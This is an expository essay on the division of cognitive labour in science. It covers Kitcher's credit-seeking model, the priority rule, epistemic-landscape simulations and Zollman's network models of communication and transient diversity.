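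A return function gives a method's chance of success for any number of people working on it. Kitcher assumes that this chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each extra person and levels off at a ceiling, which is the chance of success with unlimited labour. He also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when they get one.

He then compares two ways of distributing the inquirers. The community's best distribution gives it the highest chance of success, while the individually rational distribution results when each person chooses as a lone truth-seeker would. The problem Kitcher raises is that the two can differ a great deal.

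### Ten inquirers and two theories

Suppose that theory A is true with probability 0.7 and its only rival, theory B, with probability 0.3. If *n* of ten inquirers work on the true theory, their chance of establishing it is 1 − 0.5^*n*, as though each had an independent one-in-two chance. Work on the false theory achieves nothing. With *n* people on A and the rest on B, the community's chance of success is

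0.7 × (1 − 0.5^*n*) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^(10 − *n*)).

If all ten work on A, the community's chance of success is 0.7 × 1023/1024, or 0.699. The tenth person adds less than 0.001 to this. Working alone on B, she would add 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so moving her raises the chance to 0.849. Moving more people keeps raising it until six are on A and four are on B, when it reaches 0.7 × 63/64 + 0.3 × 15/16 = 0.970. Moving a fifth person to B would lower A's contribution by 0.011 and raise B's by only 0.009.

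| On A | On B | Community's chance of success | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.699 | 0.0699 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.849 | 0.0776 | 0.1500 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.922 | 0.0872 | 0.1125 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.957 | 0.0992 | 0.0875 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.970 | 0.1148 | 0.0703 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.1356 | 0.0581 |

Kitcher writes return functions of this shape as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the ceiling and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. He gives a general formula for the best division. With *N* inquirers, the best number to put on the more promising option is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*. In the example, *k* is ln 2 and the formula gives 5.6, so the best whole number is six.

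A lone truth-seeker chooses A. She still chooses A if she first looks at what the others are doing and then joins whichever team is more likely to succeed with her on it, because even one person on A has a 0.35 chance of success, while a team of any size on B has at most 0.3. So all ten join A, and the community's chance of success is only 0.699.

Now suppose the ten care only about credit, which the people on the successful theory share equally. (In Kitcher's version they have equal chances of winning a prize, which gives the same expected reward.) With everyone on A, each can expect 0.0699 of the credit. One person leaves because she can expect 0.15 by working on B alone. A second follows, raising her expected share from 0.0776 to 0.1125. A third gains slightly by moving, from 0.0872 to 0.0875. A fourth would drop from 0.0992 to 0.0703, so she stays, and nobody on B gains by going back.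 The community settles with seven on A and three on B, and its chance of success is 0.957. Kitcher's approximation for this stable point, *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), also gives seven on A.

So the careerists find the truth about 96 times in 100 and the truth-seekers about 70. Kitcher concludes that ambition, which people often think corrupts science, can serve the group better than devotion to truth. Stubbornness would work equally well. If three of the ten refuse to give up B, the community has the same 0.957 chance of finding the truth without offering anyone a prize. Kitcher suggests that personal investment and national loyalty might also help.

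One might object that someone who really loved the truth would want the community to find it, whoever got there first, and would volunteer to work on B. Kitcher accepts that such people would close the gap. He calls this an altruistic ideal of rationality and thinks it differs from the one philosophers have traditionally discussed. He seems right, since the volunteer agrees with everyone else about the evidence and chooses B because her labour will do the most good there.

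### Long shots and lone deserters

Ambition is less effective at drawing inquirers to theories that look very unlikely. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the community does best with seven people on A and three on B, which gives it a 0.980 chance of success. But the first person to leave A would give up an expected 0.09 of the credit for an expected 0.05, so nobody leaves, and the careerists do no better than the truth-seekers, at 0.899. Kitcher therefore limits his result to cases where the less promising option is not too unpromising.

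The interests of the group and the individual can differ very widely. With the return function in the example, the community gains by having one person work on B unless A is more than 512 times as likely as B to be true, but a careerist chooses B only if A is less than about five times as likely. Many of the opinions that a community calls dissent probably fall between those figures, where the desire for credit produces no dissenters. The community then has to rely on people who are stubborn or public-spirited, or who judge the odds differently.

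Kitcher also considers projects on which the first few workers achieve very little. Suppose a hundred inquirers face the original odds of 0.7 and 0.3, and each theory needs twenty people to reach its maximum chance of success. On his formula for such cases, one person alone on B can expect about 0.2% of the credit, compared with 0.7% if she stays on A. So everybody stays on A, although the community would be certain to succeed if it put at least twenty people on each theory. But if the head of a laboratory moves ten people to B together, each of them can expect 1.5%. Others then find it worth following, until thirty are on B. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" in laboratories can make science more flexible. A lone moral dissenter may be in much the same position as the person alone on B, and may do better as part of a sect or a campaign.

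Sometimes the community should not divide at all. If each theory needed all ten inquirers to reach its maximum chance of success, an even split would give the community a 0.5 chance of success, and putting everyone on A would give it 0.7. Kitcher's argument therefore does not justify having a minority in every case.

Kitcher also accounts for delay when he returns from methods to theories. He lets *u*₁ stand for the value of everyone working on the true theory from the start, and counts the loss from backing the false one as equally large. Dividing people and settling the question later has a smaller value, *u*₂. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems, dividing is better when *pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and *p* at 0.9, the later answer must be worth more than about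 44% of *u*₁. An answer that arrives after her father's next fall is worth little to the daughter, but it may be worth a lot to people whose parents are now sixty.

### Credit for being first

Scientists already compete for something like Kitcher's prize. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, even if a rival was only a week behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way to spread researchers across projects so that society benefits most. He thinks it is especially suitable where a second success adds little, such as working out a molecule's structure after a rival has published it.

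Weisberg (2010) explains in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the rule gives a scientist two competing incentives. She wants to be on a project that will succeed, so she is drawn to the most promising one. But she also wants to finish before anyone else, which makes a project with fewer people on it more attractive.

Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much each raises her project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, report that he found the priority rule puts more people on the more promising project, which is closer to the best distribution. In the ten-inquirer example, it puts too many there. Giving the whole prize to the first discoverer produces a split of seven and three, whereas rewarding contribution would produce the ideal six and four.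 Strevens's case differs because both projects might succeed and the second success would be nearly worthless, while in the example only one theory can be true. Rewarding contribution also requires somebody to know what each person contributed.

The rule has drawbacks that Kitcher's calculations leave out. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that it discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, since a second result earns little or no credit. Defending the rule therefore requires assuming that first results are generally sound. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines how the rule can fail and leave far too many researchers in one programme.

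### What the inquirers would have to know

The careerists in the example know exactly how many people are working on each theory and how likely each theory is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists know either of these things, and they ran simulations to find out how much this matters.

They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a 35 by 35 surface, where distance represented how readily two people communicate. Each scientist chose between two projects, one of which needed more people than the other, and earned credit according to her contribution. When they could all see what everyone else was doing, they distributed themselves as Kitcher and Strevens would predict. When each could see no further than 12 units, most worked on the easier project, although the best distribution had most on the harder one. When they could see less than 7 units, nobody worked on the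 harder project.

This happens because someone who sees few of her colleagues overestimates how much she would add to a popular project. In the ten-inquirer example, a careerist who sees nobody else expects 0.35 from A and 0.15 from B, so she chooses A. The other nine do the same, and the selfish community falls back to 0.699.

Muldoon and Weisberg also question what the probabilities mean. They argue that phlogiston was never going to explain combustion, so its real chance of success was always zero. A figure such as 0.3 can only express somebody's judgement, and people's judgements differ. When they let the scientists' estimates of difficulty vary around the true values, between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. The share rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more.

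Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that exact probabilities are an idealisation of the kind philosophers always make when they discuss evidence, and that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are working on something. Muldoon and Weisberg answer that scientists mostly talk to colleagues who work on similar things, so this sense will be biased.

The table gives Kitcher some support. Any split from eight and two to five and five gives the community a chance of at least 0.92, so scientists can misjudge the split considerably without much harm, as long as some of them work on B. The community does much worse if everyone chooses the same theory, which happened in the simulations only when the scientists were very short-sighted. Muldoon and Weisberg also accept Kitcher's first claim, that science is often right to hedge its bets, but dispute that self-interest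 alone will produce the hedging. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise denies that a good distribution depends on an invisible hand alone, because institutions inside and outside science also shape it. A body that funds a whole field, for instance, can notice gaps that a single laboratory would miss.

When Muldoon and Weisberg modelled scientists who could see very few of their colleagues' choices and whose estimates of each project's chances varied, the scientists divided themselves between the projects better than when they could see somewhat more. Some worked on the harder project because they overrated it. Muldoon and Weisberg treat this as two distortions cancelling out, but it also means that people who disagree about the odds can spread themselves over rival projects without anyone needing to see what everyone else is doing. Zollman would instead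 attribute useful diversity to limits on how quickly inquirers learn of one another's results.

### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) uses a different kind of model, in which scientists know very little at the start. Its landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares, where each square represents an approach to inquiry and its height represents the quality of that approach. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat ground and move one square at a time.

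Weisberg and Muldoon gave each simulated scientist one of three rules. "Followers" looked at the neighbouring squares and preferred higher ones that somebody had already visited. "Mavericks" preferred squares that nobody had visited. "Controls" ignored everyone else and tried to climb.

Ten mavericks found the tops of both hills in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. A few mavericks also seemed to improve the followers around them. Four hundred followers on their own explored 17% of the hillsides, and with ten mavericks added the community explored 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this increase was more than the mavericks could have achieved directly, and concluded that they had helped followers who were stuck. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, describes the idea's appeal,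 which is that explorers point the way to fruitful areas and more conventional scientists then work those areas thoroughly.

Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that the controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. The followers had a worse problem. They were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher, but the code also sent them to visited squares of equal height. A follower on flat ground therefore took one step, detected the square it had just left, and moved back and forth between the two forever.

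With the code fixed, ten followers found both hilltops in 79% of runs and ten mavericks in 75%. Ten controls, who ignored everyone else, found both in every run. The mavericks' apparent influence on the followers disappeared too. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hillsides without mavericks and 21% with fifty mavericks present, so any gain in the mixed community came from the mavericks' own exploring.

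Alexander and colleagues distinguish working on different projects, which they call epistemic coordination, from using different rules to choose projects, which they call cognitive diversity. Kitcher's ten careerists all choose by the same rule and still divide seven to three, so his argument doesn't need mavericks and this episode doesn't undermine it. To show how well a uniform population can search, Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists who all steered away from their nearest colleagues and occasionally guessed the direction of a hilltop. Half of the groups of a hundred found both hilltops within 37 steps, whereas the typical group of a hundred mavericks needed 54.

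They then tried rugged landscapes, which have many separate peaks. Each simulated scientist held a set of beliefs, and the value of any one belief depended on several of the others. Scientists could copy a change of belief that had worked for someone else. Copying made almost no difference to how well they did when the value of a belief varied unpredictably with the others, because a change that improved one set of beliefs might well spoil another. It made progress much faster when the values followed a regular pattern.

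Moral beliefs plausibly depend on one another in this way. The belief that frail parents should decide for themselves may improve a woman's outlook if she also believes she should visit every day, but make things worse for a father whose daughter doesn't believe she should visit that often. Alexander and colleagues stress that we usually don't know the shape of the landscape, so we can't tell in advance whether copying will help. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that social learning and diverse ways of searching helped only when the problems were hard enough.

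### Working on a theory one does not believe

Everyone in Kitcher's example, including the three people working on B, may think that A is probably true. Kitcher discusses this distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it because it might seem to dissolve his puzzle, since every chemist could believe the better theory while some worked on the other. He answers that someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to develop a theory she thinks false, because this is likely to lead her to more falsehoods. Doing so becomes reasonable only when she considers what the others are doing.

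Mill wanted opponents who believe what they say. By his standard, Kitcher's careerists are devil's advocates, though unusually well-motivated ones, since they get nothing unless B wins. They also find out whether the case against an accepted opinion is correct, which Mill's devil's advocate cannot be relied on to do. Once they know, Kitcher's community no longer needs a minority on that question, but Mill's still does.

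In practice the difference is smaller when the minority theory looks unlikely to be right. When the odds against B are nine to one, nobody pursues it for the credit. Anyone who does pursue it probably believes in it, as du Toit believed in continental drift. Ambitious people have even less reason to dissent on moral questions. In Mill's England, a man was more likely to lose his job for an unpopular opinion than to win a prize for it.

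Kitcher later wrote about moral inquiry, but in 1990 his subject was science, where pursuing a theory one thinks false mainly wastes time. Some ways of pursuing a moral view are equally harmless. A philosopher can develop the best case for letting frail parents decide for themselves while privately disagreeing with it. But if the daughter thinks her father should not be left at home, and leaves him there so that the community can learn how it turns out, she is treating him in a way she believes is wrong.

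## 2007 to 2010: Zollman on disagreement that lasts long enough

Kitcher's community keeps a rival theory alive by giving some people a reason to work on a theory they think is false. Zollman asked how a community could keep a rival theory alive if everyone always works on the theory they think is best. His main historical example, published in 2010, is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers.

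### Palmer and the missing bacteria

In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria cause ulcers. At about the same time, other doctors began to blame excess stomach acid. Both ideas had some evidence. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, and in 1915 doctors found that antacids relieved ulcer patients' symptoms. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that the earlier sightings were due to contamination.

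Palmer was wrong. The bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, is very hard to see with the stain he used. A few doctors still pursued the bacterial explanation. John Lykoudis, in Greece, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Australia, saw the bacteria in a human stomach using a silver stain. He and Barry Marshall then looked for them in 100 patients and, in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984), reported finding them in 58, including almost all of those with ulcers. Marshall found other doctors so hard to convince that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

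Zollman thinks the doctors who gave up on bacteria in the 1950s behaved reasonably. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, and the reports that contradicted it were small. Zollman argues that the study did so much harm because it convinced so many people at once. If fewer doctors had read it, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it, some would have kept looking for bacteria and might have found them decades earlier.

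Šešelja and Straßer have since disputed this history in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*. They argue that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing after 1954, because Palmer's methods did not justify the impression his study made. He had used hematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but shows these bacteria poorly. Two researchers had already warned about this in a paper that Palmer cited. (Zollman names a different stain, Gram's, which has the same fault.) Šešelja and Straßer conclude that information about ulcers spread too little, the opposite of Zollman's diagnosis.

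Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Doctors already had other reasons to lose interest in bacteria. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and nobody could reproduce their results. Surgeons had learned to treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors had come to blame stress.

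The search covered one language and one database, so there may have been more bacterial research elsewhere. But if hardly anyone was looking for bacteria in 1953, Palmer cannot have caused researchers to stop. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a better example will be easy to find, because communities rarely abandon a superior theory and a widely read mistake has more readers who might notice it.

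The ulcer case therefore shows that doctors neglected a good theory for decades, but not that they did so because bad news spread too widely. Zollman supports that explanation with a mathematical model, which shows at most how this could happen.

### Four researchers and a new treatment

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers who have an old treatment and a new one for the same disease. They know exactly how well the old treatment works. Researcher A puts the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, B at 0.49, C at 0.51 and D at 0.66. Each gives her patients the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D try the new one.

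An experiment has a 0.6 chance of an unfavourable result if the treatment is worse and a 0.4 chance if it is better. The new treatment is better, so the probability that C and D both get unfavourable results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

Suppose this happens and all four hear about it. By Bayes's theorem, each multiplies her odds on the new treatment by 0.4/0.6 for each unfavourable result. D's odds start at 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94 to 1. After two unfavourable results they are 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. The others' probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment. More work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never return to the better treatment.

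If D had not heard about C's result, she would have ended the round at 0.56 and tried the new treatment again. That second experiment would have had a 60% chance of favouring it.

Zollman leaves the example there, but we can take it further. If the four share everything, they abandon the new treatment once unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If C and D never hear from anyone, D still gives up when she is two results behind, so her chance of giving up is also 44%. C gives up when she is one behind, and the chance of that is 67%. But the chance that both give up is only 0.44 × 0.67, or about 30%.

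So the community is less likely to lose the better treatment if C and D do not talk. But if nobody talks, A and B will never find out that the new treatment works. For everyone to end up with the better treatment, the community needs enough communication for successes to spread, but not so much that a few early failures put everyone off it.

### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman took the general model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who had compared it to African farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. It is a bandit problem in which everyone already knows how good one of the options is. In 1998 Bala and Goyal imagined infinitely many people in a line, each able to see only the results of the people on either side. Under mild assumptions about their initial beliefs, everyone ends up choosing the better option. Bala and Goyal then added a "royal family",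 a few people whose results everybody could see. With that change, the whole population could settle on the worse option, because a run of bad luck in the royal family could mislead everyone at once.

No real community is infinite, so Zollman simulated small ones, of up to about ten people, in which the new treatment was always the better one. He compared three networks:

- In a cycle, the inquirers form a ring and each sees the results of her two neighbours.
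- A wheel is a cycle in which one inquirer also exchanges results with everyone else.
- In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results.

Each simulated inquirer started with a random degree of belief in the new treatment. Each round, she used whichever treatment she thought better and updated on her own results and those of her neighbours. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old treatment or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure the new one was better. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times.

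Communities arranged in a cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by wheels and then complete networks, in which everyone sees everyone else's results. When ten inquirers compared an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works 50.1% of the time, they found the better one in about 97% of runs on a cycle and 89% on a complete network.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) named this difference the Zollman effect, the gain in a community's chance of reaching the truth when its members see fewer of one another's results. They found that it largely disappears when the problem is easier or the community is large.

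The complete network does worse than the wheel even though it has nobody at its centre. This suggests that the wheel's problem is not simply that the central person's bad luck reaches everybody. Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of failure was density, the number of links as a share of all possible links. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the community in two.

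The reason is the same as in the example of the four researchers. People only get evidence about the new treatment while somebody is using it, and in a dense network one run of bad luck can make everybody stop. Zollman compared a complete network of six people with the most reliable network of that size. In the complete network, about four times as many people changed treatment after disappointing results. If only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

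Communities with few links are more reliable but slower, because news of success spreads as slowly as news of failure. Small gains in reliability sometimes came with many more rounds. Adding people slowed the community down further in a cycle but sped it up in a complete network.

A sparse network does even more harm if the new treatment is worse. Every connected community then eventually goes back to the old treatment, however much its members communicate, so a sparse network adds no reliability and leaves some patients on the worse treatment for longer. Zollman's simulations assume that the new treatment is better, so they do not show that a community should restrict communication whenever someone proposes a new treatment. He thinks the right balance between speed and reliability depends on the circumstances.

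### When neither method is well known

In Zollman's 2007 model, everybody knows how good the old treatment is, and there are only two possibilities for how good the new one is. He dropped both assumptions in 2010. In the 2010 model, inquirers choose between two methods without knowing the success rate of either, and each rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

An inquirer's opinion of a method consists of two positive numbers, α and β. They work like a stock of imaginary successes and failures that she has before she starts. Formally, her belief about the success rate *x* is a beta distribution, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to *x*^(α − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(β − 1). Her best estimate of the rate is α/(α + β). If she then sees *n* trials with *s* successes, she adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β, so her new estimate is

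(α + *s*)/(α + β + *n*).

Suppose she begins with α = 1 and β = 3 for method 1, and α = 3 and β = 1 for method 2. Her estimates are 0.25 and 0.75, so she uses method 2. She tries it ten times and succeeds eight times. Her numbers for method 2 become 11 and 3, and her estimate rises to 11/14, or 0.79. Her estimate for method 1 is still 0.25, because she has learned nothing about it.

Zollman uses a learner with these two estimates to show how someone can get stuck. Suppose method 1 really works 80% of the time and method 2 works 75% of the time. Her estimate for method 2 is right, and her results will keep confirming it. Her estimate for method 1 is far too low, but she never tries that method, so she doesn't find out. She would switch only if her estimate for method 2 fell below 0.25. That could happen within her first ten trials only if all ten failed, and the chance of that is about one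 in a million. She will probably use the worse method for the rest of her career.

A neighbour's results can lead her to the better method. Suppose he started with a higher opinion of method 1, so he tries it 100 times while she tries method 2 100 times, and each gets exactly the expected number of successes. Her estimate for method 1 becomes 81/104, or 0.78, and her estimate for method 2 becomes 78/104, or 0.75, so she switches to method 1. But if he had an unlucky start and gave up on method 1 after ten trials, she would have seen only those ten results.

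In Zollman's simulations the methods were much harder to tell apart. One worked 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each inquirer tried her chosen method 1,000 times in every round, and a run lasted 10,000 rounds. Zollman drew the initial values of α and β at random from 0 to 4. He counted a run as a success only if everybody ended up with the better method.

In 1,000 trials, the better method produces 500 successes on average and the worse one 499, but luck typically moves each figure by about 16. If two inquirers compare 1,000 trials of each, the worse method will do better about 47% of the time. They would need about two million trials of each method to make the real difference twice as large as the typical difference due to luck, and a community can easily drop one of the methods long before then.

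The ranking of networks stayed the same, with the cycle ahead of the wheel and the wheel ahead of the complete network. Among networks of up to six people, denser ones again did worse on average. So the effect does not depend on having one familiar method and one new one.

Zollman's result depends on the assumption that nobody tries a method she thinks worse just to learn about it. He gives four reasons for assuming this. First, he thinks it is close to how scientists choose their methods. Second, scientists get promotions and grants for success now, which discourages them from spending time on a method that looks inferior. Third, an inquirer who can see her colleagues' results has a reason to leave the experimenting to them, since she learns as much from their trials as from her own without having to use a method she thinks worse. If they all think this way, nobody experiments. Finally,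 he considers the assumption a useful starting point even if it is unrealistic, because later models can show what changes when scientists care more about the future.

*Communication and Diversity* (2014), a lecture on the model, points out that Zollman also judges individuals and groups by different standards. An individual does well if she chooses the method that is best by her current beliefs, while a group does well if it ends up with the method that really is best. This difference might partly explain the apparent conflict between individual and group success. But Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, who judged both by their long-run success, still found cases where one succeeds and the other doesn't.

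### Stubborn inquirers

If communities fail because their members give up too quickly, they might do better with members who are harder to persuade. Karl Popper had suggested that science needs a little dogmatism, because new theories are tested properly only when people defend the old ones.

In Zollman's model, a stubborn person is someone with large values of α and β. Suppose two people think a method works half the time, and then both see eight successes in twelve trials. The first began with α and β at 4, so her estimate rises to 12/20, or 0.6. The second began with both at 400, so his rises only to 408/812, or about 0.502.

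Zollman raised the upper limit for α and β in communities of seven. With a limit of 1,000, the cycle was still the best network and the complete network the worst. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network became by far the best.

Complete networks improved because their members no longer dropped a method after one bad run. Cycles got worse because stubborn people need a lot of evidence before they abandon a bad method, and in a cycle they get too little. Suppose someone starts with α at 4,200 and β at 2,800, so she expects a method to work 60% of the time when it really works 50%. After a million trials, her estimate is 0.5007. That is still off by 0.0007, and the two methods differ by only 0.001. If everyone uses this method, someone in a complete network of seven sees a million trials in 143 rounds, while someone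 in a cycle needs 333.

Many of the stubborn communities with few links had still not agreed on a method after 10,000 rounds, and Zollman counted this as failure. He describes their disagreement as lasting indefinitely, but a simulation that stops can't show that. The update rule suggests that the disagreement would eventually fade, because the real trials would so outnumber the imaginary ones that the initial opinions stopped mattering. But 10,000 rounds is such a long time that taking longer to agree is, in practice, much the same as never agreeing.

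Stubbornness helps only if people stubbornly favor different methods. Zollman's starting values are random, so both methods usually have supporters. If all seven people began with a strong preference for the worse method, they would take longer to discover the better one than people with weaker preferences. Recommending stubbornness to a real community is therefore risky, because friends and colleagues often share prejudices.

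### Disagreement that ends

In Zollman's model, a community needs people to keep using both methods until they have enough evidence to choose well, and then to agree. Zollman calls this temporary disagreement "transient diversity". Either limited communication or stubbornness can produce it, but the two together tend to make the disagreement last too long.

Later researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of problem-solving. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things help groups in this way, including people's reluctance to change what they are doing and errors in passing on information. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever maintains diversity can also do harm by stopping scientists from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. In his recent survey, Zollman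 also accepts that these measures slow agreement, and adds that some are especially likely to leave a community polarised.

Kitcher did not have to worry about disagreement lasting too long, because in his model everyone recognises a correct answer once somebody finds it and stops pursuing the other theory. Zollman's inquirers get only noisy results, and no single result settles the question. They can therefore fail by never agreeing, as well as by agreeing on the wrong method. Zollman suggests that if doctors had been both stubborn and badly informed, they might still be arguing about what causes ulcers.

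Zollman's inquirers are also more sincere than Kitcher's careerists, because nobody has to work on a theory she disbelieves. Zollman sees this as an advantage of his account. The doctor who prescribes the new drug believes it is better for her patient. Similarly, a daughter who leaves her father at home because she thinks it is right is not experimenting on him, even if other families learn from what happens to him.

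In this respect, Zollman's dissenters resemble the sincere opponents Mill wanted. But Mill also thought that a community loses something when the last opponent of a true opinion disappears, because the others may forget why it is true. There is no such loss in Zollman's model. Once everyone else has found the better method, the one person still using the other gets worse results. This doesn't refute Mill, because the model only records which method people use and how well they expect it to work, not whether they understand why one method is better.

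Zollman's model also requires dissenters to act on their opinions. Mill wanted people to be freer to speak than to act, but inquirers in the model learn only from one another's results. A doctor who believes in and argues for the new drug but prescribes the old one gives her colleagues no evidence about the new one. The same would be true of a woman who argues that frail parents should decide for themselves while her own father lives in a care home.

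## 2017 to 2025: how far Zollman's result holds

In Zollman's simulations, one treatment was only 0.1 percentage points better than the other. In 2017 Rosenstock and colleagues reran his model with easier problems to see how much the result depended on that small difference. They varied the new treatment's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per inquirer each round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the community from 4 to 100 people. They compared two of Zollman's networks, the sparse cycle and the complete network, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting.

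### Why the effect disappears on easy questions

With ten inquirers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank quickly as the new treatment got better, because misleading early results became less likely. Suppose five of the ten start with the new treatment, and everyone sees the 5,000 trials those five run in the first round. If fewer than half of those trials succeed, the new treatment looks worse than the old one. The table compares the chance of this with the cycle's advantage in the simulations.

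| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance that 5,000 trials make it look worse | Advantage of the cycle in finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 44% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 8% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 0.02% | none |

When the new treatment works 52.5% of the time, unlucky results rarely lead everyone to abandon it, so limiting communication has little to prevent. Both networks find the better treatment, but the cycle takes longer. Zollman wrote in 2007 that the cycle would be more reliable at any settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never found it less reliable, so it may keep an advantage too small for their simulations to detect.

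Large communities also have little to gain from limiting communication. A hundred inquirers collect so much data that they rarely go wrong, even when the treatments are only 0.1 percentage points apart. In that case, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Whether such a delay is worth it depends on how long people will go on using the treatment. If, on average, a quarter of the people in the cycle are still using the worse treatment during the extra 1,957 rounds, that does as much harm as putting everybody on it for 489 rounds. The complete network leaves everybody on the worse treatment in 0.88% of cases, so its expected harm reaches the same level after about 55,000 rounds.

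The effect is stronger when each round produces less data. With the new treatment at 51%, the cycle's advantage grew as Rosenstock and colleagues cut the number of trials per round. An inquirer who reconsiders after every ten patients will sometimes give up on the new treatment after a short run of failures, which someone who waits for a thousand results would hardly notice.

In 2016 Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated communities of eight whose members sometimes tried the option they thought was worse. The cycle did better than the complete network when members seldom experimented this way, and worse when they often did. Rosenstock and colleagues compared inquirers who experimented 5% of the time with inquirers who experimented 35% of the time. Each network's advantage shrank when the better option became easier to recognise.

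If scientists took Zollman's result as advice, they would share less data in exactly the cases where data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better for some scientists to keep testing the option that looks worse, or for everyone to insist on more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Scientists could then still use all the available evidence. Because nobody knows which settings of the model, if any, resemble a real research community, they conclude that we should be somewhat less worried that scientists communicate too much.

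### A fragile claim and a sturdier one

The claim that communities do better when their members communicate less is therefore fragile. In Zollman's model, it holds only when there are few inquirers, little data and nearly equal options. His broader claim, that transient diversity helps, has much wider support.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a 2023 review by Paul Smaldino and three colleagues, finds the same pattern in six families of models. Some are bandit problems like Zollman's, and others use rugged landscapes. In one model, a firm and its employees learn from each other, and the firm's beliefs end up more accurate if employees are slow to adopt them. In another, people mix ingredients into potions, and each successful potion becomes an ingredient for better ones. A population split into small groups that meet only occasionally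 does better than one in which everyone sees everything, because the groups can make different discoveries and later combine them.

Smaldino and colleagues list eight ways of keeping a group's solutions diverse. These include starting with people who hold different views or search in different ways, as well as seeming faults such as distrusting outsiders or copying inaccurately. In one landscape model, people who copied a colleague's solution had some chance of keeping their own version of each part, and groups did better as that chance rose to one half. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* (Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone, 2022) reports that such partial copying also keeps solutions diverse in groups where everyone can see everyone else.

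The review claims that any mechanism that prolongs diversity will improve the solution the group finally reaches. This is a strong claim, and agreement between six families of models supports it less than it seems to, because the models share several assumptions. They all assume that the problem is well defined, that individuals are unlikely to solve it alone, that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better, and that everyone wants the group to succeed. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that when people don't agree on which solution is better, a variety of perspectives can end in stalemate. They also note that the benefits of the mechanisms do not simply add up. If something else already keeps people's solutions different, limiting communication may make the group perform worse.

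The kind of diversity in a group also matters. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* describes simulated groups whose members had different levels of skill. These differences only slowed the groups down on simple problems and had no consistent effect on complex ones.

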